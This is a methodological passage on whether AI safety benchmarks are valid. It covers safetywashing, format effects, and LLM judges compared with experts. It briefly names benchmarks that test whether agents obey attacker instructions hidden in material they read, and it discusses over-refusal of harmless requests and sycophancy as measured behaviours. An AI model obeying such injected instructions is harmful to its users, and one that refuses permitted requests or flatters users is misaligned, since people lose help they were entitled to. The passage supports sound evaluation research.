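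Small panels also make estimates for individual items unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel in half, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 76%. A tester with 20 models should be cautious about deleting an item because of its estimated discrimination.

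### When a mixed score is still useful

A score can be useful without measuring a single attribute. A cost-of-living index combines rent and the price of bread, which don't have to rise together or share an underlying cause. The index is useful if its weights match what people buy. Stewart and colleagues accept that a mixed safety score can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they object to reading it as a measure of one tendency.

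The weights then need a justification. In HarmBench, each category's weight is its share of the items. Copyright makes up 25% of the items and chemical or biological harm 14%, so reciting song lyrics counts for more in total than helping with a chemical weapon. A regulator would probably not choose those weights. In the table of four models at the start, counting each cybercrime item three times would give model A 75% and model B 25%, instead of 50% each. The bank would have good reason to use this weighting, while the publisher would have equally good reason to do the opposite.

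Combining benchmarks can cause a further problem if their scores are negatively correlated. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the abilities of 134 models across the eight benchmarks, a single factor explained 47% of the variance and three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but they consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging these three benchmarks therefore counts strictness twice, then partly cancels it out with the OR-Bench-Hard score.

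Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 selected items could reproduce models' ranking on this average, and found a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three benchmarks gave credit for refusing. The reversed version is a more coherent measure of strictness, but it would be a poor safety score because a model would gain points for refusing harmless questions, such as which household cleaners not to mix. The original average is closer to what most users want.

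That average can still be misleading. If it gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything and a model that answered everything would both score 50%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately, which would let a reader tell those two models apart, and justifying the weights in any total.

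## Does the score separate safety from general capability and from the test format?

A test can measure a single attribute that isn't the one it is named for. Suppose one dimension explains how models respond to all 200 harmful requests. That dimension might be general capability, if weaker models often misread a request and help by mistake. It might also come from the format, if some models write in a style that the LLM judge tends to count as a refusal. The items would correlate in either case, so the tester has to compare the refusal score with other measures.

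Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explained how to separate an attribute from the method used to measure it. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends on both. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* gives the example of courage, which researchers can measure by asking people about themselves or by asking their friends. A high self-rating could come from courage or from boastfulness, and the friends' reports help to distinguish the two.

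### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske's design needs at least two attributes, each measured by at least two methods. In the invented example below, a tester measures refusal and bias in 50 models. In the multiple-choice refusal test, a model picks the better of two replies to a harmful request. In the free-response version, the model writes its own reply and an LLM judge scores that reply. The bias tests use the same two formats. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on all four tests. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

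| | Refusal, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Refusal, free response | Bias, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Refusal, free response | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Bias, free response | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Tests of the same construct in different formats should clearly agree. Here the correlations are only 0.20 for refusal and 0.15 for bias. With 50 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the two refusal tests may not be related at all.
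- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither construct nor format. They are, but 0.20 and 0.15 are barely above 0.10.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs in the same format. They are far lower, since those correlations are 0.70 and 0.65.
- The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the format. Checking this takes at least three constructs.

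Agreement between formats is convergent evidence, and the other three requirements concern discriminant evidence. In this matrix, the multiple-choice refusal score predicts a model's score on a multiple-choice bias test better than it predicts whether the model will refuse a harmful request in its own words. Repeating the tests would not reveal the problem, because all four are reliable. The tester would have good evidence for both metrics if the pattern were reversed, with correlations of about 0.7 within each construct and 0.2 within each format.

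Psychologists often found matrices as bad as this one. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may mostly have rated classmates by how much they liked them.

If all six correlations were about 0.75 instead, the formats would give similar results, but the scores would not distinguish refusal from bias. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this problem with a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of task. The data therefore gave no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability.

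The methods in a matrix also have to be really different. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* used three language models as its methods for rating the interests that suit different occupations. Their ratings of the same interest correlated at 0.949 on average. According to the study, this shows agreement between models rather than accuracy, since the three had partly overlapping training data and worked from the same prompt. Similarly, a tester who replaced one LLM judge with another would learn little about whether free-response scores agree with multiple-choice ones.

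### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether AI safety benchmarks have the same problem as the social intelligence test. The title is the paper's term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which ranged from school maths to medical exams. After rescaling each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

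capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after arranging the scores so that higher always meant safer. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
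|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

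For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues suggest that some safety research commits the *jangle fallacy*, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. They estimate that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability.

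A benchmark may not be prone to safetywashing and still fail to separate safety from capability. Developers can't improve a WMDP score just by building a more capable model, so Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing. But its correlation of −0.88 with capability means that capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in models' ranks. WMDP therefore adds little to a capability test for ranking ordinary chat models, though it is still useful for checking whether someone has removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

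A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation of about zero. The jailbreak results are also imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.31 would run from about −0.63 to 0.08, but some of the models came from the same families.

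The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability also depends on which models are tested. Ren and colleagues' panel ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. On a panel that wide, any test that very small models can't follow will correlate with capability. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of subjects lowers correlations, so the same benchmark might look more distinct from capability on a panel of only the strongest models.

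Sometimes a change to the scoring rule is enough to separate the two. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that is right with probability p whenever it states confidence c, the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose model A always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B always states 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. B gets the better (lower) score although its calibration is worse. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU, but only 0.20 for a measure that leaves out the second term.

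### Do benchmarks for the same safety concept agree?

Later work has found a less uniform link between safety scores and capability. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that knowledge scores track AI agents' success at tasks but don't consistently track their safety. Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark mainly with capability, which leaves open whether safety benchmarks agree with each other.

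*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) studied both questions by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers assigned each benchmark to a concept, mostly using the categories of the HELM benchmark collection or the description in the benchmark's original paper. They ran at most 1,000 items from each benchmark and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

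The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, so the rankings meant little. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, and inspection of the answers showed that models were losing marks for the format of their answers. One of these benchmarks, bAbI, includes questions such as how to get from the office to the garden. The expected answer was "west north", but the instructions asked for a single word. 47 of the models scored zero on all 52 questions of this kind.

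Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between those intended to measure the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Correlations between two refusal benchmarks, two bias benchmarks or two benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were often near or below zero. A developer could therefore choose a benchmark on which its model looks unbiased, even if the model ranks near the bottom on another bias benchmark. An analysis of individual answers with item response theory gave similar results.

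The capability benchmarks correlated with one another, but, leaving aside summarisation, two benchmarks for the same capability concept correlated no more strongly, on average, than two for different concepts. This is the pattern in which all six correlations are about 0.75, and it gives little reason to treat "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores as measures of different things.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' results, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.04. The finding is stronger evidence that these safety concepts have little in common than that their benchmarks all measure capability instead of safety.

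Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest exception. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, and models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal (average correlation −0.42). The correlation was −0.51 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among the 26 newer ones. This could mean that developers have become better at making models refuse harmful requests without also declining harmless ones.

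Refusal and over-refusal scores may still reflect a single underlying strictness that raises one and lowers the other, even though the two kinds of benchmark separate. Desai and colleagues' analysis of individual answers found that refusal and over-refusal needed separate dimensions more than any other pair of concepts. However, in the model with one shared dimension, a higher value always improves scores, so the model can't represent a trait with opposite effects. The researchers reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they don't describe doing so for over-refusal. The correlation of −0.42 is some evidence against pure strictness, which would give a value closer to −1 if the tests were reliable.

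Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their main tests separately on the older and newer models, and the results of eight held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts was wider among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21).

### How much does the format matter?

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for race and gender, so we can compare whether scores agree because they measure the same bias or because they come from the same benchmark. If the benchmarks measure gender bias, their gender scores should agree closely. Desai and colleagues found instead that race and gender scores from the same benchmark were much more strongly correlated than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72.

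This looks like the bad matrix in the invented example, but format may not fully explain it. Two scores from one benchmark share its instructions, its scoring rule and its developers' idea of what bias is. A model might treat race and gender similarly in hiring decisions but behave quite differently when it has to guess who committed a crime.

Desai and colleagues then looked at scoring formats across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For every pair of benchmarks, they used regression to predict the correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They ran the analysis twice, with the formats grouped in different ways:

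| Formats compared | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with an LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge and everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

When the benchmarks were sorted into three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they were sorted only by whether an LLM judge scored the answers, the coefficient for concept fell slightly below zero. Using a different default judge for four of the benchmarks barely changed this result.

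The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. All the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge except the multiple-choice task from SG-Bench, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. Because judge scoring and refusal overlap almost completely, the regression can attribute agreement to the format when it comes from the concept. The concept coefficient then mostly reflects the distinction between reasoning and comprehension, and the capability benchmarks have already been shown not to separate well.

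The SG-Bench task is an exception to this overlap. Its rankings of models were more similar to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the free-response refusal benchmarks. For instance, its correlation with a benchmark of law school admission questions was 0.50. One explanation is that a multiple-choice test requires a model to recognise a safe answer, while a free-response test measures whether it gives one.

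One benchmark can't establish a general effect of format. Researchers would also need to convert several free-response refusal tests to multiple choice and have an LLM judge score some reasoning tests. If the judged reasoning scores correlated with the judged refusal scores, the case for a format effect would be much stronger.

### Does BBQ measure bias or reasoning?

BBQ is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, roughly, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't mention anyone's strength. A model might choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it fails to detect that the information is missing.

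Earlier researchers had found that BBQ's accuracy score seemed to belong with reasoning tests, and Desai and colleagues checked this with a *relabelling statistic*:

average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks.

The vertical bars remove the sign of each correlation ρ. A positive result means the benchmark correlates more strongly with reasoning than with its own label. For BBQ accuracy, the result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), and it was positive among both the older models (0.12) and the newer ones (0.18).

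Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the link with reasoning comes from BBQ's *disambiguated* questions, in which the passage contains the answer. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous questions, like the one about Maria and John, had a correlation of −0.37. The accuracy score that Desai and colleagues tested averages the two kinds, so half of it depends on questions that a model can answer by reading carefully.

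The relabelling statistic is a difference between two averages, so it could be positive because BBQ is close to reasoning or because it is far from the other bias benchmarks, which often disagree with one another too. The result is therefore good evidence that BBQ accuracy shouldn't be used as a measure of bias in general, but weaker evidence that BBQ measures only reasoning.

DecodingTrust-Fair gave a similar result. In this benchmark, models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the predictions are compared across races and genders. Its relabelling statistic in favour of knowledge was 0.14. This result deserves more caution because Desai and colleagues chose to test the benchmark after noticing that it correlated highly with knowledge benchmarks in the same data, so a positive result was likely.

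The kind of mistake a model makes can help separate bias from poor reasoning. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 ambiguous questions right. One model's 20 errors are split evenly between stereotyped and unstereotyped answers, while the other's are all stereotyped. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second shows a clear bias. BBQ has a separate bias score for this purpose, but developers more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so readers could easily have mistaken an improvement in reading for an improvement in fairness.

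### When benchmarks disagree

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two measures of the same attribute disagree: neither measures it, only one does, or the attribute is not a single thing. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that benchmarks are bad, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which, like a cost-of-living index, combines components that don't have to correlate with each other.

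The researchers' grouping also lowers some of the correlations. Their "unsafe behaviour" group includes both WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons, and a test of sycophancy. There is no obvious reason for a model that knows less virology to flatter its users less. Low correlations within this group are mainly a reason to avoid such a broad label. Low correlations among the refusal benchmarks are harder to explain this way, because most of those benchmarks give a model harmful requests and check whether it declines.

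Random error can also weaken agreement. The correlation a tester should expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Noise pulls correlations towards zero. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.52. Desai and colleagues used a setting that makes models' answers vary between runs, so noise could explain some of the weak agreement. But it can't explain a pair of refusal benchmarks that reliably rank models in opposite orders.

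To distinguish these explanations, a tester can rerun each benchmark to see how much of the disagreement is noise. If the concept has several parts, benchmarks for the same part should agree, as HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text formed a separate group. If a benchmark is bad, reading its transcripts should reveal the fault, such as counting apologies as refusals.

### When safety tracks capability

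A safety score can be useful even if it correlates strongly with capability. A company that wants a chat model to answer customers' medical questions should prefer one that repeats fewer myths, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Capability can also make a model safer. An agent that understands what a command will delete is less likely to wipe a customer's files by accident, so it would be surprising if capability and accidental damage were uncorrelated.

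Capability has a correlation of 0.81 with TruthfulQA scores, so it accounts for about 66% of the variation in models' ranks on the benchmark. The rest is partly noise, but it may also reflect differences in truthfulness between equally capable models, which a buyer would want to know about.

The correlation undermines the claim that a higher score shows progress on safety in particular. If a developer releases a larger model and its TruthfulQA score rises, the increase in size may fully explain the improvement. A rise in such a score also doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen. Ren and colleagues point out that the same growth in capability gives models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

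To support the stronger claim, a developer could take two copies of one model, give one the safety training and give the other an equal amount of unrelated training. If the copies then differed in refusal scores but not in capability, that would be good evidence that the score responds to safety training, even if the score correlates with capability across models generally. Ren and colleagues doubt that rules about holding the model constant will last, because people have ignored similar rules before. They would rather build the separation into the metric, as the better measure of calibration does. That is a good solution when the scoring formula can be split this way, but nobody has an equivalent formula for refusal.

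Developers of a new metric can at least check how it relates to existing ones. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so a tester could run a new refusal benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings at fairly low cost. It would be best to include a second test format and to write down the expected correlations first, as with any nomological network.

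## Does the score agree with an accepted standard measured at the same time?

A concurrent validity study compares a score with a standard that people already have good reason to trust. The standard must be trustworthy because two refusal benchmarks can rank models alike when they share a fault, such as a judge that counts apologies as refusals. Suppose an LLM judge can mark 10,000 answers to harmful requests overnight, while three specialists in online crime need a week to review 200. If the judge's marks agree closely enough with the specialists', the tester can use the judge in their place.

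### Designing the study

The tester first has to choose a criterion that deserves more trust than the score. Specialists who work out whether an answer would actually help a fraudster are a better choice than those who skim it for dangerous words. An older automatic benchmark would be cheaper, but its mistakes would become part of the standard. At least two specialists should mark each answer to show how much they disagree, because that disagreement limits how closely any score can match their judgments.

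The criterion also has to be independent of the score. Specialists who have seen the judge's mark may adjust their own towards it, and specialists who know which company built the model may mark it leniently, so the tester hides the judge's mark and the company's name. A less obvious problem arises if the tester used the specialists' earlier comments to write the judge's instructions. The judge might then agree with the specialists on the answers they commented on but not on others, so the study needs new answers.

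The judge and the specialists should mark the same answers. If the judge marks answers from March and the specialists mark answers from April, they could disagree because the model was updated in between.

The result also depends on which answers the tester samples. If models refuse 95% of requests, 200 random answers will include only about ten failures. To get more, the tester can add answers that the judge marked as bad. But a sample full of very good and very bad answers produces higher correlations than ordinary use would, so the tester should report the sampling rule with the result.

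The results should cover agreement in both rank and level. In the invented table below, each figure is a model's refusal rate.

| Model | LLM judge | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 76% |
| B | 90% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 66% |
| D | 80% | 61% |
| E | 70% | 52% |

The rank correlation is 1, but the judge's figures are 19 points too high on average. A company that wants the strictest model will pick A using either set of figures, but one that releases every model with a refusal rate above 75% will release four models if it relies on the judge and one if it relies on the specialists.

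The intraclass correlation, which measured agreement among the three psychiatrists, has two versions that treat this gap differently. The *consistency* version ignores a constant difference between raters and gives 1.00 for this table. The *absolute agreement* version counts that difference as disagreement and gives 0.33. A reader who sees only "intraclass correlation 1.00" could easily assume that the judge's percentages are right.

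### LLM judges against experts

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to assess the dangerous capabilities of 12 commercial models. The judge gave each model a defence score for how well it resists repeated attempts to get harmful help, and a harm score for how usable its harmful answers are when it complies, both from 0 to 100. To check the judge, three experts independently scored 50 transcripts for each type of score without seeing the model's name or the judge's score.

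| Comparison | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another (absolute agreement) | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Judge with experts' average (rank correlation) | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Judge with experts' average (intraclass correlation) | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Judge's average minus experts' average | +23.8 points | +18.4 points |
| Range expected to hold 95% of the differences | −28 to +75 | −14 to +50 |

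The judge ranked the transcripts in roughly the same order as the experts but gave higher scores for both defence and harm, which made models look safer on defence and more dangerous on harm. Differences among the experts don't explain this, since even the most generous expert gave an average defence score of 62.9, about 20 points below the judge's 82.5.

Subtracting 23.8 from every defence score would not fix the problem, because the gap was 17 points for transcripts that the judge called safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for unsafe ones, where a mistake matters most. After the subtraction, scores would be about 7 points too low for the safe transcripts and about 16 points too high for the unsafe ones.

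Jin and colleagues conclude that their LLM judge can rank models but can't measure absolute risk. That conclusion is reasonable for defence. The judge's ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.988 with the average ranking from five other LLM judges, though those judges could share its errors.

The harm ranking is less secure. The experts' check compared individual transcripts, and a judge can order transcripts fairly well while still scoring one developer's models too high or too low. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave answers from GPT models harm scores 7.9 points higher than the other LLM judges' average. For other model families, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. The 12 models' harm scores all lie within 8.6 points of one another, so a bias of this size could move a GPT model past most of the others.

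*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found a possible bias in the opposite direction. The study deleted half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models noticed that something was missing or answered too confidently. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, its own rate of overconfident answers was 14%, the second lowest of the four. With judges from the other three companies, its rate was 30%, the third lowest. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. Adjusting for that reduced the estimated bias in its own favor from 16 points to about 11, and with so few conversations the true bias could be zero.

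Afrasyab also compared the four judges with two clinicians on 50 answers. The judges approved of 66% to 84% of the answers, while the stricter clinician approved of 52% and the more lenient one 70%. The judges' approval rates were therefore 14 to 32 points above the stricter clinician's, and ranged from 4 points below to 14 points above the more lenient clinician's. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the answers, so there is no single correct level to compare the judges with. Even among the 31 answers that all four judges approved of, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter.

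### Two checks on a mental-health judge

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users with problems such as depression or psychosis. The model held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and LLM judges rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

To validate the judge's ratings of single exchanges, the researchers recruited 27 doctors and checked their medical licences. The doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, without knowing which chatbot had written a reply or how the judge had scored it. The sample included 31 to 47 exchanges from each of the judge's ten score levels. This sampling tests the judge well across its whole scale, but it probably gives a higher correlation than a random sample would.

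The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at only 0.41 with one another's. Weilnhammer and colleagues infer that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement, but that is a low standard when clinicians agree so little. If 0.41 is the reliability of one doctor's rating, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.64 (√0.41), so 0.49 should be compared with 0.64 rather than 1. A single doctor's rating is still a poor criterion. Several ratings per exchange would have been a better criterion, but 270 of the 375 exchanges had only one rating. Ten doctors gave a specialty or said they had none, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist.

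The correlation of 0.49 also doesn't show whether the judge's ratings were about as high as the doctors'. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating it, so it would be the same if every doctor had rated every exchange three points higher.

The criterion for whole conversations was one psychiatrist's scores. The psychiatrist was Veith Weilnhammer himself, who scored a third of the conversations, and his scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge's. The paper calls this "strong absolute agreement", but it reports ICC(3,1), which normally measures consistency and gave 1.00 in the invented table despite the 19-point gap. Weilnhammer also helped to write the simulated users and choose the risks the judge checks for, so his scores probably agree with the judge's more than an outside psychiatrist's would.

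The two results can't simply be added together, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the single exchanges and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the whole conversations. The study uses the Opus ratings to compare chatbots, and it checked those ratings against only one person's, Weilnhammer's.

The evidence reasonably supports saying that one chatbot behaved worse than another, but it only weakly supports treating any particular score as dangerous. Weilnhammer and colleagues define the point where a conversation turns risky as the first reply with a score of at least 7. However, neither check shows that clinicians would also give those replies a 7.

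### When no accepted standard exists

A Norwegian public agency choosing a chat model may find no safety benchmark for Norwegian public services and have no money to build one. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for this situation. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model questions the target model, and a judge model grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The tool then converts the average grade to a score out of 100.

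The score should first respond to a known difference. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which were altered to remove the tendency to refuse while leaving capability about the same. With the more capable auditors and judges, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the altered one was between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

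The target model should also account for more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge does. For each of these, the researchers calculated

partial η² = variation due to that source / (variation due to that source + unexplained variation).

The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures don't have to add up to 1 because each has its own denominator. The target mattered most, but the auditor and judge mattered enough that scores from different set-ups are not comparable.

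Finally, the score should be stable. Gautam and colleagues compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. The 0.9 figure understates the error because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and 8.3/9 is 0.92. A fairer estimate is that a ten-run average typically misses the long-run average by nearly 3 points, which is still smaller than the 5- to 20-point differences the tool is meant to find.

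Passing these checks shows that the score responds to the target's behaviour rather than to noise or the testing set-up, but Gautam and colleagues state that it does not prove construct validity. Local experts would still have to judge whether the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. The altered models differ mainly in refusal, so the checks provide little evidence about confident but wrong advice. The researchers leave comparison with human judgement and tests of whether the checks would reject a deliberately bad tool to future work.

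A program that counts apologies would probably pass all three checks, since a model that has lost its tendency to refuse also apologises less, and the number of apologies depends mainly on the target and is fairly stable over ten runs. But the program would still give a high score to a model that apologises and then helps. The checks therefore can't replace a criterion, though they are useful for discarding scores that are mostly noise, and some of the 38 scores from another auditing tool, Petri, failed them.

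Gautam and colleagues also explain why a good rank correlation is not enough to choose a judge. A judge that rates every critical failure as "low severity" and every minor one as "pass" can still rank the conversations correctly while missing all the critical failures. They therefore counted how often a local judge gave a low-severity or passing rating to a failure that GPT-5 had rated as serious. The smallest judge missed 44% of these failures and the two best missed about 10%, while GPT-5 missed 4% when it graded the conversations again. These rates measure disagreement with another language model, and experts might disagree with GPT-5 too.

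### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

Developers who want to compare AI agents can choose from several safety benchmarks, but none is an accepted standard. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Youting Wang and colleagues examined whether four of these benchmarks could stand in for one another:

- R-Judge has a model label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.
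- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, though they had AgentDojo results for only five.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of unsafe records that it labels "unsafe":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

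Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a model that labels every record "unsafe" would get an F1 of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, between 0.30 and 0.57. If 90% of the records were unsafe, labeling every record "unsafe" would give an F1 of 0.947.

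F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of them, the most of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so giving the same answer for every record scores 0.5. Of the five models below the F1 baseline, Mistral Nemo gets 0.63 on this measure, but Claude 3 Haiku gets only 0.51, so not all five are good at the task.

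### What a small panel can show

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised safe records in R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. Their earlier results for seven models had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two. That trade-off seemed plausible because an overcautious model might both flag harmless records and refuse harmful tasks.

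Chance alone could explain the early result. If the two scores were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 about one time in seven. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between recognising safe records and knowledge scores on MMLU also shrank as more models were added, from 0.85 for the first nine to 0.16 for 20.

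The correlation of +0.02 in the larger panel is too imprecise to show that the two benchmarks are unrelated. If the 18 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.45 to +0.48. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

Before running a study, a tester can calculate its *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true correlation that it would have an 80% chance of detecting with a conventional 5% test. For n independent models, this is approximately

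tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3)),

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

| Models in the panel | Minimum detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues report the same figure of 0.62 for their 18 models. A true correlation of 0.4 would matter to anyone choosing a model, but they put their study's chance of detecting one at about 35%. Related models provide less information than independent ones, so the real limits are worse than those in the table.

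Even a panel this small can show, without a correlation, that the benchmarks are not interchangeable. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89) but labelled the smallest share of R-Judge's safe records as safe (4%). This doesn't invalidate either benchmark, since they test different behaviour. Some of the AgentHarm score may also reflect inability to complete the tasks rather than restraint, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

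### Adjusting for capability

If more capable models do better on both a safety benchmark and a criterion, the two will correlate even if the safety score measures nothing beyond capability. *Partial rank correlation* removes the effect of capability. The tester ranks the models on the safety score, the criterion and capability, then uses each model's capability rank to predict its other two ranks and records the errors. The correlation between the two sets of errors shows whether models that score higher on the safety benchmark than their capability predicts also do better than predicted on the criterion.

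In the standard version, the result can be calculated directly from the three ordinary rank correlations. Suppose a safety score correlates 0.5 with the criterion and 0.7 with capability, and capability correlates 0.6 with the criterion. The partial correlation is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14.

Most of the original 0.5 came from capability. The rest is the score's *incremental validity*, or how much it adds to predicting the criterion beyond capability alone.

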